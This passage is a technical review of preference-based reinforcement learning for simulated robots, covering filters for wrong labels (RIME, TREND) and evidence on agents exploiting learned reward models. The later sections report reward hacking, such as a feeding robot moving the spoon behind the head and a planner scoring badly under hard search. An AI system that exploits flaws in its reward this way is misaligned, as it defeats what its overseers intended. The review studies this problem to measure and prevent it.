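RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE that removes suspect labels before the reward model trains on them. The filter relies on earlier findings that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A label that contradicts the reward model's prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong.

The filter uses each label's loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the answer the teacher gave. Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ and the wrong answer at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

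$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, every wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35 and is easy to find. If $\rho$ is above 0.69, the losses of right and wrong labels can overlap. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of one half, so the guarantee holds only if the model already ranks every correctly labelled pair in the right order.

RIME can't measure $\rho$ directly because it doesn't know which labels are correct. It uses the largest loss among the labels it trained on at the last update, and sets the threshold at

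$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + 0.5\rho + \beta_t s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term makes the filter more lenient early on and when losses vary widely, as they may when the agent starts to behave in new ways. RIME keeps the labels below this threshold. It reverses labels with a loss above 6.9, to which the model gives a probability of less than 0.001, and ignores the rest.

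Reversing a label amounts to pseudo-labelling a pair that the teacher labelled the opposite way. It requires 99.9% confidence, the same as SURF's stricter threshold.

With 30% of the labels wrong, $\tau_{\text{lower}}$ settled at about 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press. These losses correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49, so on Button Press RIME eventually kept almost no labels that disagreed with its own predictions. If the model overrates sliding, the filter can discard the correct labels that would have fixed the mistake.

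#### The warm start

This kind of filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start. PEBBLE's reward model is untrained when the first labels arrive, and PEBBLE also discards the critic from the exploration phase. Cheng and colleagues found that when 30% of the labels were wrong, the agent's performance dropped sharply at this point, because the new critic learned from a poor reward model and the policy lost what it had gained from exploring.

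RIME therefore trains the reward model during exploration to predict the novelty reward, rescaled to between −1 and 1. Since the critic has learned from the same reward, RIME can keep the policy, the critic and the reward model when the queries begin. The novelty reward differs from the task reward, but the warm start makes the transition less abrupt and gives the filter a better reward model than a randomly initialized one.

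On Walker with 30% wrong labels, the return was 431 for PEBBLE, 483 with only the warm start, 457 with only the filter and reversals, and 741 with the full method. On Button Press, the filter and reversals alone raised success from 22% to 65%, and the full method reached 80%. The warm start mattered more on Walker, probably because Walker had only 1,000 labels and Button Press had 20,000.

#### How much RIME helped

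The next table compares PEBBLE and RIME over five runs, with fixed budgets and a growing share of wrong labels. The arm results are success rates.

| Task | Labels | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Walker | 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
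| Button Press | 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Button Press | 10,000 | RIME | 100% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

RIME helped most when 20% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, it did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and worse on Hammer. In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues doubled the label budgets once the error rate reached 20%, and gave Hammer 80,000 labels at 30%.

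More labels didn't help much at higher error rates. When 40% of the labels on Walker were wrong, RIME's return was 498 with 1,000 labels and 555 with 10,000. The correct ranking should still be learnable at this error rate with unlimited data, so evidently either 10,000 labels were far too few or the filter was discarding too many correct ones.

A much simpler filter achieved part of the same benefit. It ignores up to 30% of the labels, choosing those with the largest losses. With 30% of the labels wrong, it reached 74% success on Button Press (80% for RIME) and a return of 295 on Quadruped (301 for RIME), but it did clearly worse than RIME on Walker and Hammer. The share it discarded matched the true error rate, which would be unknown with a human teacher.

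Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student answered 100 queries for RIME and 100 for PEBBLE, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each pair. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a backflip reward written by experts, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. RIME had failed on Cheetah with 40% random errors, even when given 10,000 labels. The tasks differ, but the students' disagreements were probably less harmful than random errors. Some may have involved pairs that were nearly equal, or backflips that the students judged by different criteria from those in the reward.

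### Methods that save labels, tested with wrong ones

SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net all improve on PEBBLE when labels are few but all correct. Cheng and colleagues tested them with five label error rates of up to 30%. The table gives the averages over all five rates, with ten runs at each.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
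| Cheetah | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

All three methods did worse than PEBBLE on every task, though some matched or beat it at low error rates and fell behind only as the rate rose. Cheng and colleagues concluded that methods designed to save labels depend too much on the quality of those labels.

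SURF's result on Walker is the strongest evidence that pseudo-labelling makes label errors worse. A wrong label can make the reward model confident in a wrong ranking, which the pseudo-labels then reinforce. Cropping adds to the problem by turning one wrong label into many wrong examples. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because SURF always used both. SURF's low score on Cheetah may not be due to wrong labels, because it also did badly there with 500 perfect labels.

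Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) retested four of these methods in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows each method's average final returns over five runs with 20% random errors. Walker and Cheetah had 1,000 labels, Quadruped 4,000 and the arm tasks at least 20,000.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 563 | 424 | 615 | 633 |
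| Cheetah | 584 | 340 | 632 | 555 |
| Quadruped | 175 | 145 | 192 | 328 |
| Button Press | 1,103 | 1,442 | 565 | 3,395 |
| Sweep Into | 217 | 493 | 250 | 1,331 |
| Hammer | 1,608 | 1,631 | 1,319 | 2,616 |

SURF again did worse than PEBBLE on the walking and running robots, but not on the arm tasks. Pseudo-labels therefore don't always make label errors worse. They may do less harm on the arm tasks because those tasks have thousands of correct labels, which can outweigh a mistake before the model becomes confident in it.

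The table also confirms RIME's advantage on Quadruped and the arm tasks, but not on Walker or Cheetah. With 30% random errors on Walker, RIME's return was 363 and PEBBLE's was 535, whereas Cheng and colleagues had reported 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE with the same number of labels. Li and colleagues' averages both had standard deviations well over 150, so part of this difference may be chance.

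### TREND: reward models that select labels for each other

RIME's filter can reinforce the reward model's mistakes, because the model helps determine which labels it learns from. To avoid this, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward networks that select labels for each other. In every training batch, each network picks the 60% of labels on which its loss is smallest. The second network trains on the first one's selection, the third on the second's and the first on the third's. The networks start from different random weights and receive the labels in different orders, so they should make different mistakes.

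On Hammer with 40% of the labels wrong, about 80% of the labels TREND selected were correct. Since it selects 60% of the labels, it would keep about 48 of every 60 correct labels and 12 of every 40 wrong ones. When each network trained on its own selection instead, the agent did better than with PEBBLE but worse than with TREND. Huang and colleagues note that the best share to select would match the share of correct labels, which is 60% here. As with the simpler filter, choosing that share requires a good estimate of the error rate.

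TREND also uses expert demonstrations, one for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. The agent starts by imitating them, instead of exploring for novelty as in PEBBLE, and keeps imitating them while it learns from the reward model. The demonstrations make up half of each training batch at first and a quarter after 50,000 steps.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on these three tasks, with five runs each and 20% to 40% of the labels wrong. With 40% wrong, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three. PEBBLE and RIME received the same demonstrations, and on average they either reached about half TREND's success rate or failed completely.

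On Button Press with 40% of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed, label selection alone gave a success rate of about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. More than half of the improvement came from giving the agent correct behaviour to copy. Imitation keeps the agent close to behaviour that works, which limits how far it can follow the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them.

Huang and colleagues also used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, which compared images of the robot. On Drawer Open, 36% of its labels were wrong. TREND succeeded about 90% of the time, while an earlier method that learned from all the labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly. If half the answers to a two-way choice are wrong at random, no filter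 can recover the teacher's preference from them.

### R2N: ignoring irrelevant inputs

Even when every label is right, a reward model can go wrong if its inputs contain a lot of irrelevant information. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, give the example of a robot learning to tidy a toy room while children play noisily nearby. Their method, R2N ("Robust-to-Noise"), addresses noise in the robot's observations, not in the labels.

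R2N starts by removing a random set of connections from the reward model's input layer. At regular intervals during training, it cuts the weakest remaining connections and adds the same number where the gradient indicates that new ones would affect the loss most. Over time, the connections should concentrate on the inputs that help predict the teacher's preferences. R2N applies a similar process to the agent's networks.

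In the tests, irrelevant numbers made up 90% of the state on Walker and Cheetah and 70% on Humanoid. Walker's state normally has 24 numbers, so the reward model had to find them among 240. A simulated teacher used the true reward to label the clips. Adding R2N to PEBBLE sped up learning and raised the final return on all three tasks.

R2N might also help with wrong labels, because irrelevant inputs make such labels easier to memorise. If a random number happens to be high in one clip, the network can use it to fit a wrong label on that clip without learning anything about the robot's movement. Muslimani and colleagues did not test this.

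### Errors that depend on the clips

Mistake is equally likely to reverse any answer. Li and colleagues argue that people's errors depend on what the clips show, and they test several versions of this idea:

- **Similarity:** errors are more likely when two clips are alike. The probability of an error is one divided by the squared distance between the clips, up to a maximum of 1. In another version, a neural network first compresses the clips, and the distance is between the compressed versions.
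- **Magnitude:** errors are more likely when the clips differ greatly in one feature, such as the average size of the torques at the robot's joints. Large torques can make a movement look unstable.
- **Margin:** the teacher gives the wrong answer on the pairs for which the reward model's predicted totals are closest.
- **Hybrid:** errors depend on a weighted mix of the margin and either similarity or magnitude.

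The table shows the returns of RIME and PEBBLE on two tasks with 30% of the labels wrong. The hybrid here combines similarity and margin.

| Type of error | Cheetah, RIME | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Button Press, RIME | Button Press, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 473 | 466 | 2,782 | 259 |
| Similarity | 381 | 399 | 1,306 | 744 |
| Magnitude | 440 | 307 | 3,477 | 290 |
| Margin | 182 | 322 | 865 | 518 |
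| Hybrid | 295 | 514 | 1,124 | 513 |

On Button Press, switching from random errors to similarity errors cut RIME's return by more than half and almost tripled PEBBLE's. PEBBLE benefits because confusing two similar clips does little damage. RIME loses its advantage because it can no longer detect the errors.

Margin errors fall where the filter is weakest. If the model gives each answer a probability of one half, a wrong label has a loss of only 0.69. This is below both thresholds at which RIME settled in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so the filter would keep the label. A correct label would also have taught the model most on these pairs. Early in training, the model may predict almost equal totals for a walk and a slide because it has learned little about either.

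Margin errors are more of a stress test than a realistic model of a person, though, because a person has no access to the reward model's predictions. Li and colleagues also built a harsher test, which reverses the labels that the filter is least likely to catch. On Cheetah with 40% of the labels wrong, RIME's return was 309 with random errors but 26 with these. On Walker, however, RIME did better with these errors than with random ones at every error rate, and a weakness in the filter can't explain that result.

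The other types of error also had less consistent effects on Walker. When 30% of the labels were wrong, RIME did better with six of the eight non-random types, including the harsher test, than with random errors. Across Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, non-random errors led to lower returns than random ones in 83% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were wrong, but in only 46% when 20% were wrong. Each result comes from five runs, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

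#### Did RIME fail?

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can beat RIME in most settings. They state that RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but their tables of final returns give 81%, 50% and 28%. On the arm tasks, RIME had the highest return in 45 of the 60 cases for which they report results for all four methods.

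RIME failed most clearly on Cheetah with hybrid errors in 40% of the labels, where its return was almost zero while PEBBLE still reached 280. A filter can therefore do worse than no filter, but in these experiments it helped more often than it hurt on Quadruped and the arm tasks.

#### Labels from vision-language models

Li and colleagues also used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a vision-language model, as teachers. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the smallest was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on pairs of similar images. The agent still reached a return of −201 (closer to zero is better), compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. The two larger models made far fewer errors, but their labels led to worse returns than random errors at the same rates. Each of those results comes from a single run.

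The share of wrong labels therefore poorly predicts how well an agent will learn. If most errors involve similar clips, one remedy is to show the teacher clips that differ more. Driss and colleagues did this by training a population of agents.

Li and colleagues tried another remedy on Walker with similarity errors, adding a rule to RIME that ignores the labels on the most similar pairs. When the rule ignored the same share of labels as the teacher got wrong, the agent consistently did better than with RIME alone. When the error rate was unknown and the rule ignored half of all labels, it still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions assume that the researcher already knows which kind of pair the teacher tends to misjudge.

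## How much exploitation followed when feedback was scarce

In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues claimed that human feedback can prevent reward exploitation, based on experiments with a Walker robot. When they trained an agent on the benchmark's reward, it achieved the maximum score but walked on only one leg. They then trained an agent on their own answers to 200 queries, and it walked on both legs.

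The fault here was in Walker's hand-written reward, which doesn't require the robot to use both legs. A perfect simulated teacher uses the same reward, so it wouldn't prefer a gait just for using both legs. The human teachers fixed the problem by giving the agent a different goal rather than helping it learn the old one more accurately. A normalised return of 1 on Walker, which PEBBLE reached with 1,400 labels, therefore doesn't rule out a robot that walks on one leg.

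Lee and colleagues judged the two gaits by eye and published five video frames of each. The experiment shows that people can correct a fault in a hand-written reward by comparing clips. It doesn't measure whether an agent exploits errors in the reward model trained on those comparisons, which is the greater danger when labels are scarce.

### B-Pref's plots of learned and true reward

Lee and colleagues concluded from their plots for *B-Pref* that PEBBLE's learned rewards were "reasonably well-aligned" with the true ones. The plots cover only the trained agent's behaviour, so they can't reveal errors in the rewards for other behaviour.

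The labels used for these plots came from the Oracle teacher. Lee and colleagues published no such plots for Mistake or Stoc, the teachers with which PEBBLE often did badly.

The plots could also miss exploitation by the trained agent. The two rewards have different scales, so a reader can compare only the shapes of the curves. Suppose a robot slides along steadily, with a true reward of 0.1 and a learned reward of 0.9 at every step. Both curves would be flat and look well aligned. A high true return rules this out for a successful agent, but that evidence is separate from the plot.

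### When the queries end

PEBBLE's reward model stops changing once the query budget runs out, but the agent keeps training on it. The table shows when the queries run out under the published schedules. For comparison, the last column assumes that every run lasts a million steps.

| Experiments | Task | Labels | Last query, in steps | Share of the run still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE* | Walker, Cheetah | 400 to 1,400 | 200,000 | 80% |
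| *PEBBLE* | Quadruped | 400 to 1,400 | 400,000 | 60% |
| *PEBBLE* | Button Press and similar | 2,500 | 94,000 | 91% |
| *PEBBLE* | Button Press and similar | 10,000 | 375,000 | 63% |
| *PEBBLE* | Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 | 940,000 | 6% |
| *B-Pref* | Walker | 500 to 2,000 | 200,000 | 80% |
| *B-Pref* | Quadruped | 500 to 2,000 | 300,000 | 70% |
| *B-Pref* | Button Press, Sweep Into | 10,000 or 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 0% |

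On the walking and running tasks, a smaller budget means smaller batches, but the last batch still comes at the same point in training. In the original *PEBBLE* arm experiments, the batch size did not depend on the budget, so a smaller budget also ran out sooner. A poor result with 2,500 labels in those experiments could be due to the small number of labels or to the labels stopping early.

Suppose a walking robot first tries lunging after 300,000 steps. The reward model assigns 0.8 per step to lunging and 0.6 to walking, but the true reward for lunging is only 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the predicted return is 80 for lunging and 60 for walking, so the robot switches to lunging.

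If the teacher is still answering queries, the next batch comes within 20,000 steps on Walker's schedule. If some of its pairs compare the lunge with a walk, the labels will lower the lunge's reward, and relabelling will apply the lower reward to every stored lunge. If the budget has already run out, nothing corrects the mistake, and the agent spends the remaining 700,000 steps improving its lunge.

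A long period without queries is not necessarily harmful. On Walker, PEBBLE matched SAC using 1,400 labels, the last of which it received after about 200,000 steps. With smaller budgets, it is harder to tell whether exploitation occurred, because the published learning curves show only the true return. If that return fell after the last query, exploitation would be a likely cause, but reinforcement learning can also become unstable even when the reward is correct.

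### New agents trained on finished rewards

McKinney and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models. Their method for learning the rewards resembled PEBBLE, with SAC and relabelling, but it had no exploration phase and used randomly chosen queries. The simulated teacher gave noisy labels according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

#### HalfCheetah

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a running robot similar to Cheetah, whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for large actions. A single reward network learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, in 50 batches of 40. McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, so the interval between batches grew from 20,000 to 160,000 steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents with each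 model.

With more training, the original agents earned higher true returns, but the new agents earned lower ones. Someone who looked only at the original agents would have concluded that longer training improved the method. McKinney and colleagues report that new agents often had low true returns, but do not say how many failed.

The researchers suspect that the mix of labelled clips was responsible. Most clips from a run of 8 million steps showed fast running, while those from a run of 1 million steps covered the whole range from poor to good. A reward model trained almost entirely on good running has little information about how a beginner should improve. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers varied the length of training and did not directly vary the mix of clips.

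The HalfCheetah result is also not clear evidence of exploitation. McKinney and colleagues reported the new agents' true returns but not their learned returns. The new agents may have found behaviour that the model overrated, or the model may have given them too little guidance to learn to run at all.

#### Grid worlds

A smaller experiment shows exploitation more clearly. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. The reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons between pairs of 30-step clips. These clips contain 150,000 steps, which would be 375 per cell if spread evenly, but the original agents mostly stayed inside, so there were often too few steps from the outside room.

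McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward network with the average of five, using 20 random seeds. The original agents did about equally well with either. With five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. With a single network, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

The researchers could calculate a near-optimal policy for each learned reward in this grid, so poor policy learning did not cause the failures. The single networks gave some cells in the outside room a higher reward than any cell inside, and the new agents went there. Averaging five networks reduced these errors because the networks rarely overrated the same cell by the same amount.

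The failures did not occur in a simpler 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner. New agents did slightly better there than the original ones, and longer training did not significantly harm them. The reward model's EPIC distance from the true reward still began to grow after 400,000 steps, so a larger distance did not mean worse behaviour on this task.

PEBBLE averages three reward networks, which should give it some protection against exploitation. QPA is more exposed because it uses a single network and queries only recent behaviour, most of which should be competent late in training. McKinney and colleagues found failures under these two conditions. Nobody appears to have trained new agents on QPA's rewards.

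### Does the reward have to work for another agent?

One could reply to these results that a reward model only has to work for the agent that trained with it, and that the robot's owner can delete it after training. McKinney and colleagues partly accept this. The tests by Metcalf and colleagues give it some support, since PEBBLE's frozen rewards sometimes trained new agents successfully. Where they failed, the original agent may still be good.

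But new labels protect the original agent only until the last query, so the reply doesn't cover the rest of training. On Walker, the original agent would spend 80% of a million-step run on a reward that nobody corrects. It has an advantage over a new agent because it can already walk when this phase begins, and its buffer holds many examples of the kinds of behaviour that were labelled. But SAC keeps the agent trying varied actions, so it can still find behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Whoever trains the agent therefore has to check its behaviour at the end of training, not at the last query.

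Deleting the reward model also means collecting new labels if, for example, the robot gets a heavier leg or has to walk on ice. FLoRA, Marta and colleagues' method for changing a robot's style, requires an existing reward model.

### Exploitation by a planner

Some robots still use the reward model after training, to plan each action. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured how much such a planner exploits a reward learned from 300 to 2,000 labels. Its results are the most direct evidence on small label budgets, although the planner works differently from PEBBLE.

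The planner starts from a policy trained to imitate the labelled behaviour. At every step it takes the policy's next 20 actions and adds random noise to produce 256 candidate plans. It runs them all in the simulator and adds up each plan's learned reward, $\hat J$. The robot then carries out the first action of a weighted average of the plans, where plan $i$ has a weight proportional to

$$\exp(\hat J_i / \lambda)$$

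The temperature $\lambda$ controls how strongly the planner favours plans with higher learned reward. If the learned rewards of two plans differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring plan gets 3% more weight at $\lambda = 3$, a setting Bakshi and Bose call gentle search. At $\lambda = 0.01$, or hard search, it gets about 22,000 times as much weight as the other plan. The planner uses the true simulator, so wrong predictions about how the robot will move can't cause it to fail.

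The table shows the true return for each kind of search. The crowd labels come from *Uni-RLHF*'s paid workers, and the simulated teacher was noisy.

| Task | Source of the reward | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,000 crowd labels | 480 | 262 |
| HalfCheetah | True reward | 884 | 980 |
| Hopper | 2,000 crowd labels | 468 | 356 |
| Hopper | True reward | 575 | 396 |
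| Drawer Open | 500 simulated labels | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer Open | 2,000 simulated labels | 899 | 948 |
| Plate Slide | 500 simulated labels | 950 | 436 |
| Plate Slide | 2,000 simulated labels | 977 | 319 |

HalfCheetah gives clear evidence of exploitation. The imitating policy earned a return of 412 without planning. Gentle search with the learned reward improved on this, but hard search with the same reward did much worse than no search. Hard search with the true reward more than doubled the return. The one-legged Hopper gives weaker evidence because its return also fell sharply under the true reward. This happened because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead, and the robot often fell over later.

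More labels made hard search safe on Drawer Open but not on Plate Slide, where the return was even lower with 2,000 labels than with 500.

The researchers also labelled 300 pairs of drawer clips themselves, in random order and without knowing the true ranking. When they had a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but failed in all 20 at temperatures of 0.1 or below. Adding the second researcher's labels, for a total of 500, did not help.

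#### Why accurate labels did not prevent it

The planner compares 256 small variations of one plan. These variations are usually more alike than the labelled clips, so the model's accuracy on held-out labels is a poor guide to how safely the planner can search with it.

Bakshi and Bose proved a limit on the possible damage. Let $\sigma_e$ be the spread of the model's errors over the $N$ candidate plans. If the planner picks at random among the $k$ plans with the highest learned return, then

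$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{learned gain} - \sigma_e \sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}$$

where both gains are relative to a random candidate. Suppose the learned returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma_e$ is 0.5. The best 64 of 256 plans have an average learned gain of about 1.3, and the penalty is 0.9, so the true return must improve by at least 0.4. The single best plan has a learned gain of about 2.8, but the penalty is 8, so the true return could fall by as much as 5.2. This is the worst case and not a forecast, but it shows why searching harder can turn a useful reward model into a harmful one.

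Bakshi and Bose tried several remedies, and labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most, which supports continued queries. Another remedy used 100 ranked pairs of candidate plans to decide how hard to search. This prevented most of the damage on Drawer Open and Plate Slide, but the planner still earned only 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return. Averaging several reward models helped in some cases and hurt in others.

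These figures can't be applied directly to PEBBLE. The planner can only choose among variations of an existing policy, while a reinforcement learning agent can move much further from the labelled behaviour over hundreds of thousands of steps. But PEBBLE's agent gets new labels during the first part of its training, whereas the planner's reward model was fixed from the start.

### Reinforcement learning on a fixed reward

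In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train one agent on a learned reward and another on the true reward, then scored both agents with both rewards. They used a large label budget, collecting 52,326 labels from a simulated teacher before training began. The labels covered the behaviour of an expert policy with varying amounts of added noise. The results are averages over three runs.

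| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Agent trained on | Learned return | True return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277 | −27 | 60% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | True reward | 124 | 129 | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47 | 1% |
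| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | True reward | 10.3 | 248 | 97% |

The agents trained on the learned reward exploited it rather than failing to learn. On every task, the trained agent scored higher than the competent agent on the learned reward but had a much lower true return.

In the feeding task, almost every labelled clip showed a spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot could get more reward by moving the spoon past the face and behind the head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it gave a very high reward to spinning. Its joint-speed inputs made this error possible. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that don't affect the true reward, the agents did much better.

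Having many labels therefore doesn't prevent exploitation if they are all collected before training. PEBBLE collects far fewer, but on its own agent's behaviour. A few labels comparing a spinning arm with a successful reach might have corrected an error that 52,326 labels on other behaviour did not.

### Overfitting to a few new labels

The style experiments of Marta and colleagues come closer to PEBBLE at small budgets, because they used PEBBLE to train their agents. On Button Press, the return on the original task was only 210 after they retrained the reward model on 200 new labels. It was 1,035 when they also trained on the original labels, and 1,290 when they used 400 new labels and no original ones.

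Two hundred labels on a narrow range of behaviour were enough to damage a reward model that had learned from thousands. Marta and colleagues did not report learned returns. The agents may have exploited the retrained reward, or it may have become too flat outside a small region to guide them to the button.

### What is missing

No one appears to have published measurements of both the learned and the true return for agents trained from scratch on a few hundred labels with PEBBLE, SURF or a similar method, so it is unknown how much exploitation contributed to poor results such as PEBBLE's on Walker with 50 labels.

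Measuring exploitation would need no extra labels. After the last query, when the reward model no longer changes, researchers could record the true return and the return under the learned reward model, and publish both for each run. If they found exploitation, they could say how much it had reduced the true return.

Even these two curves can fail to show a specific fault. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies trained on rewards computed from images, describes cases where the success rate rises while one kind of failure also becomes more common. Researchers would have to count that failure separately, which requires knowing what to look for or watching the robot.
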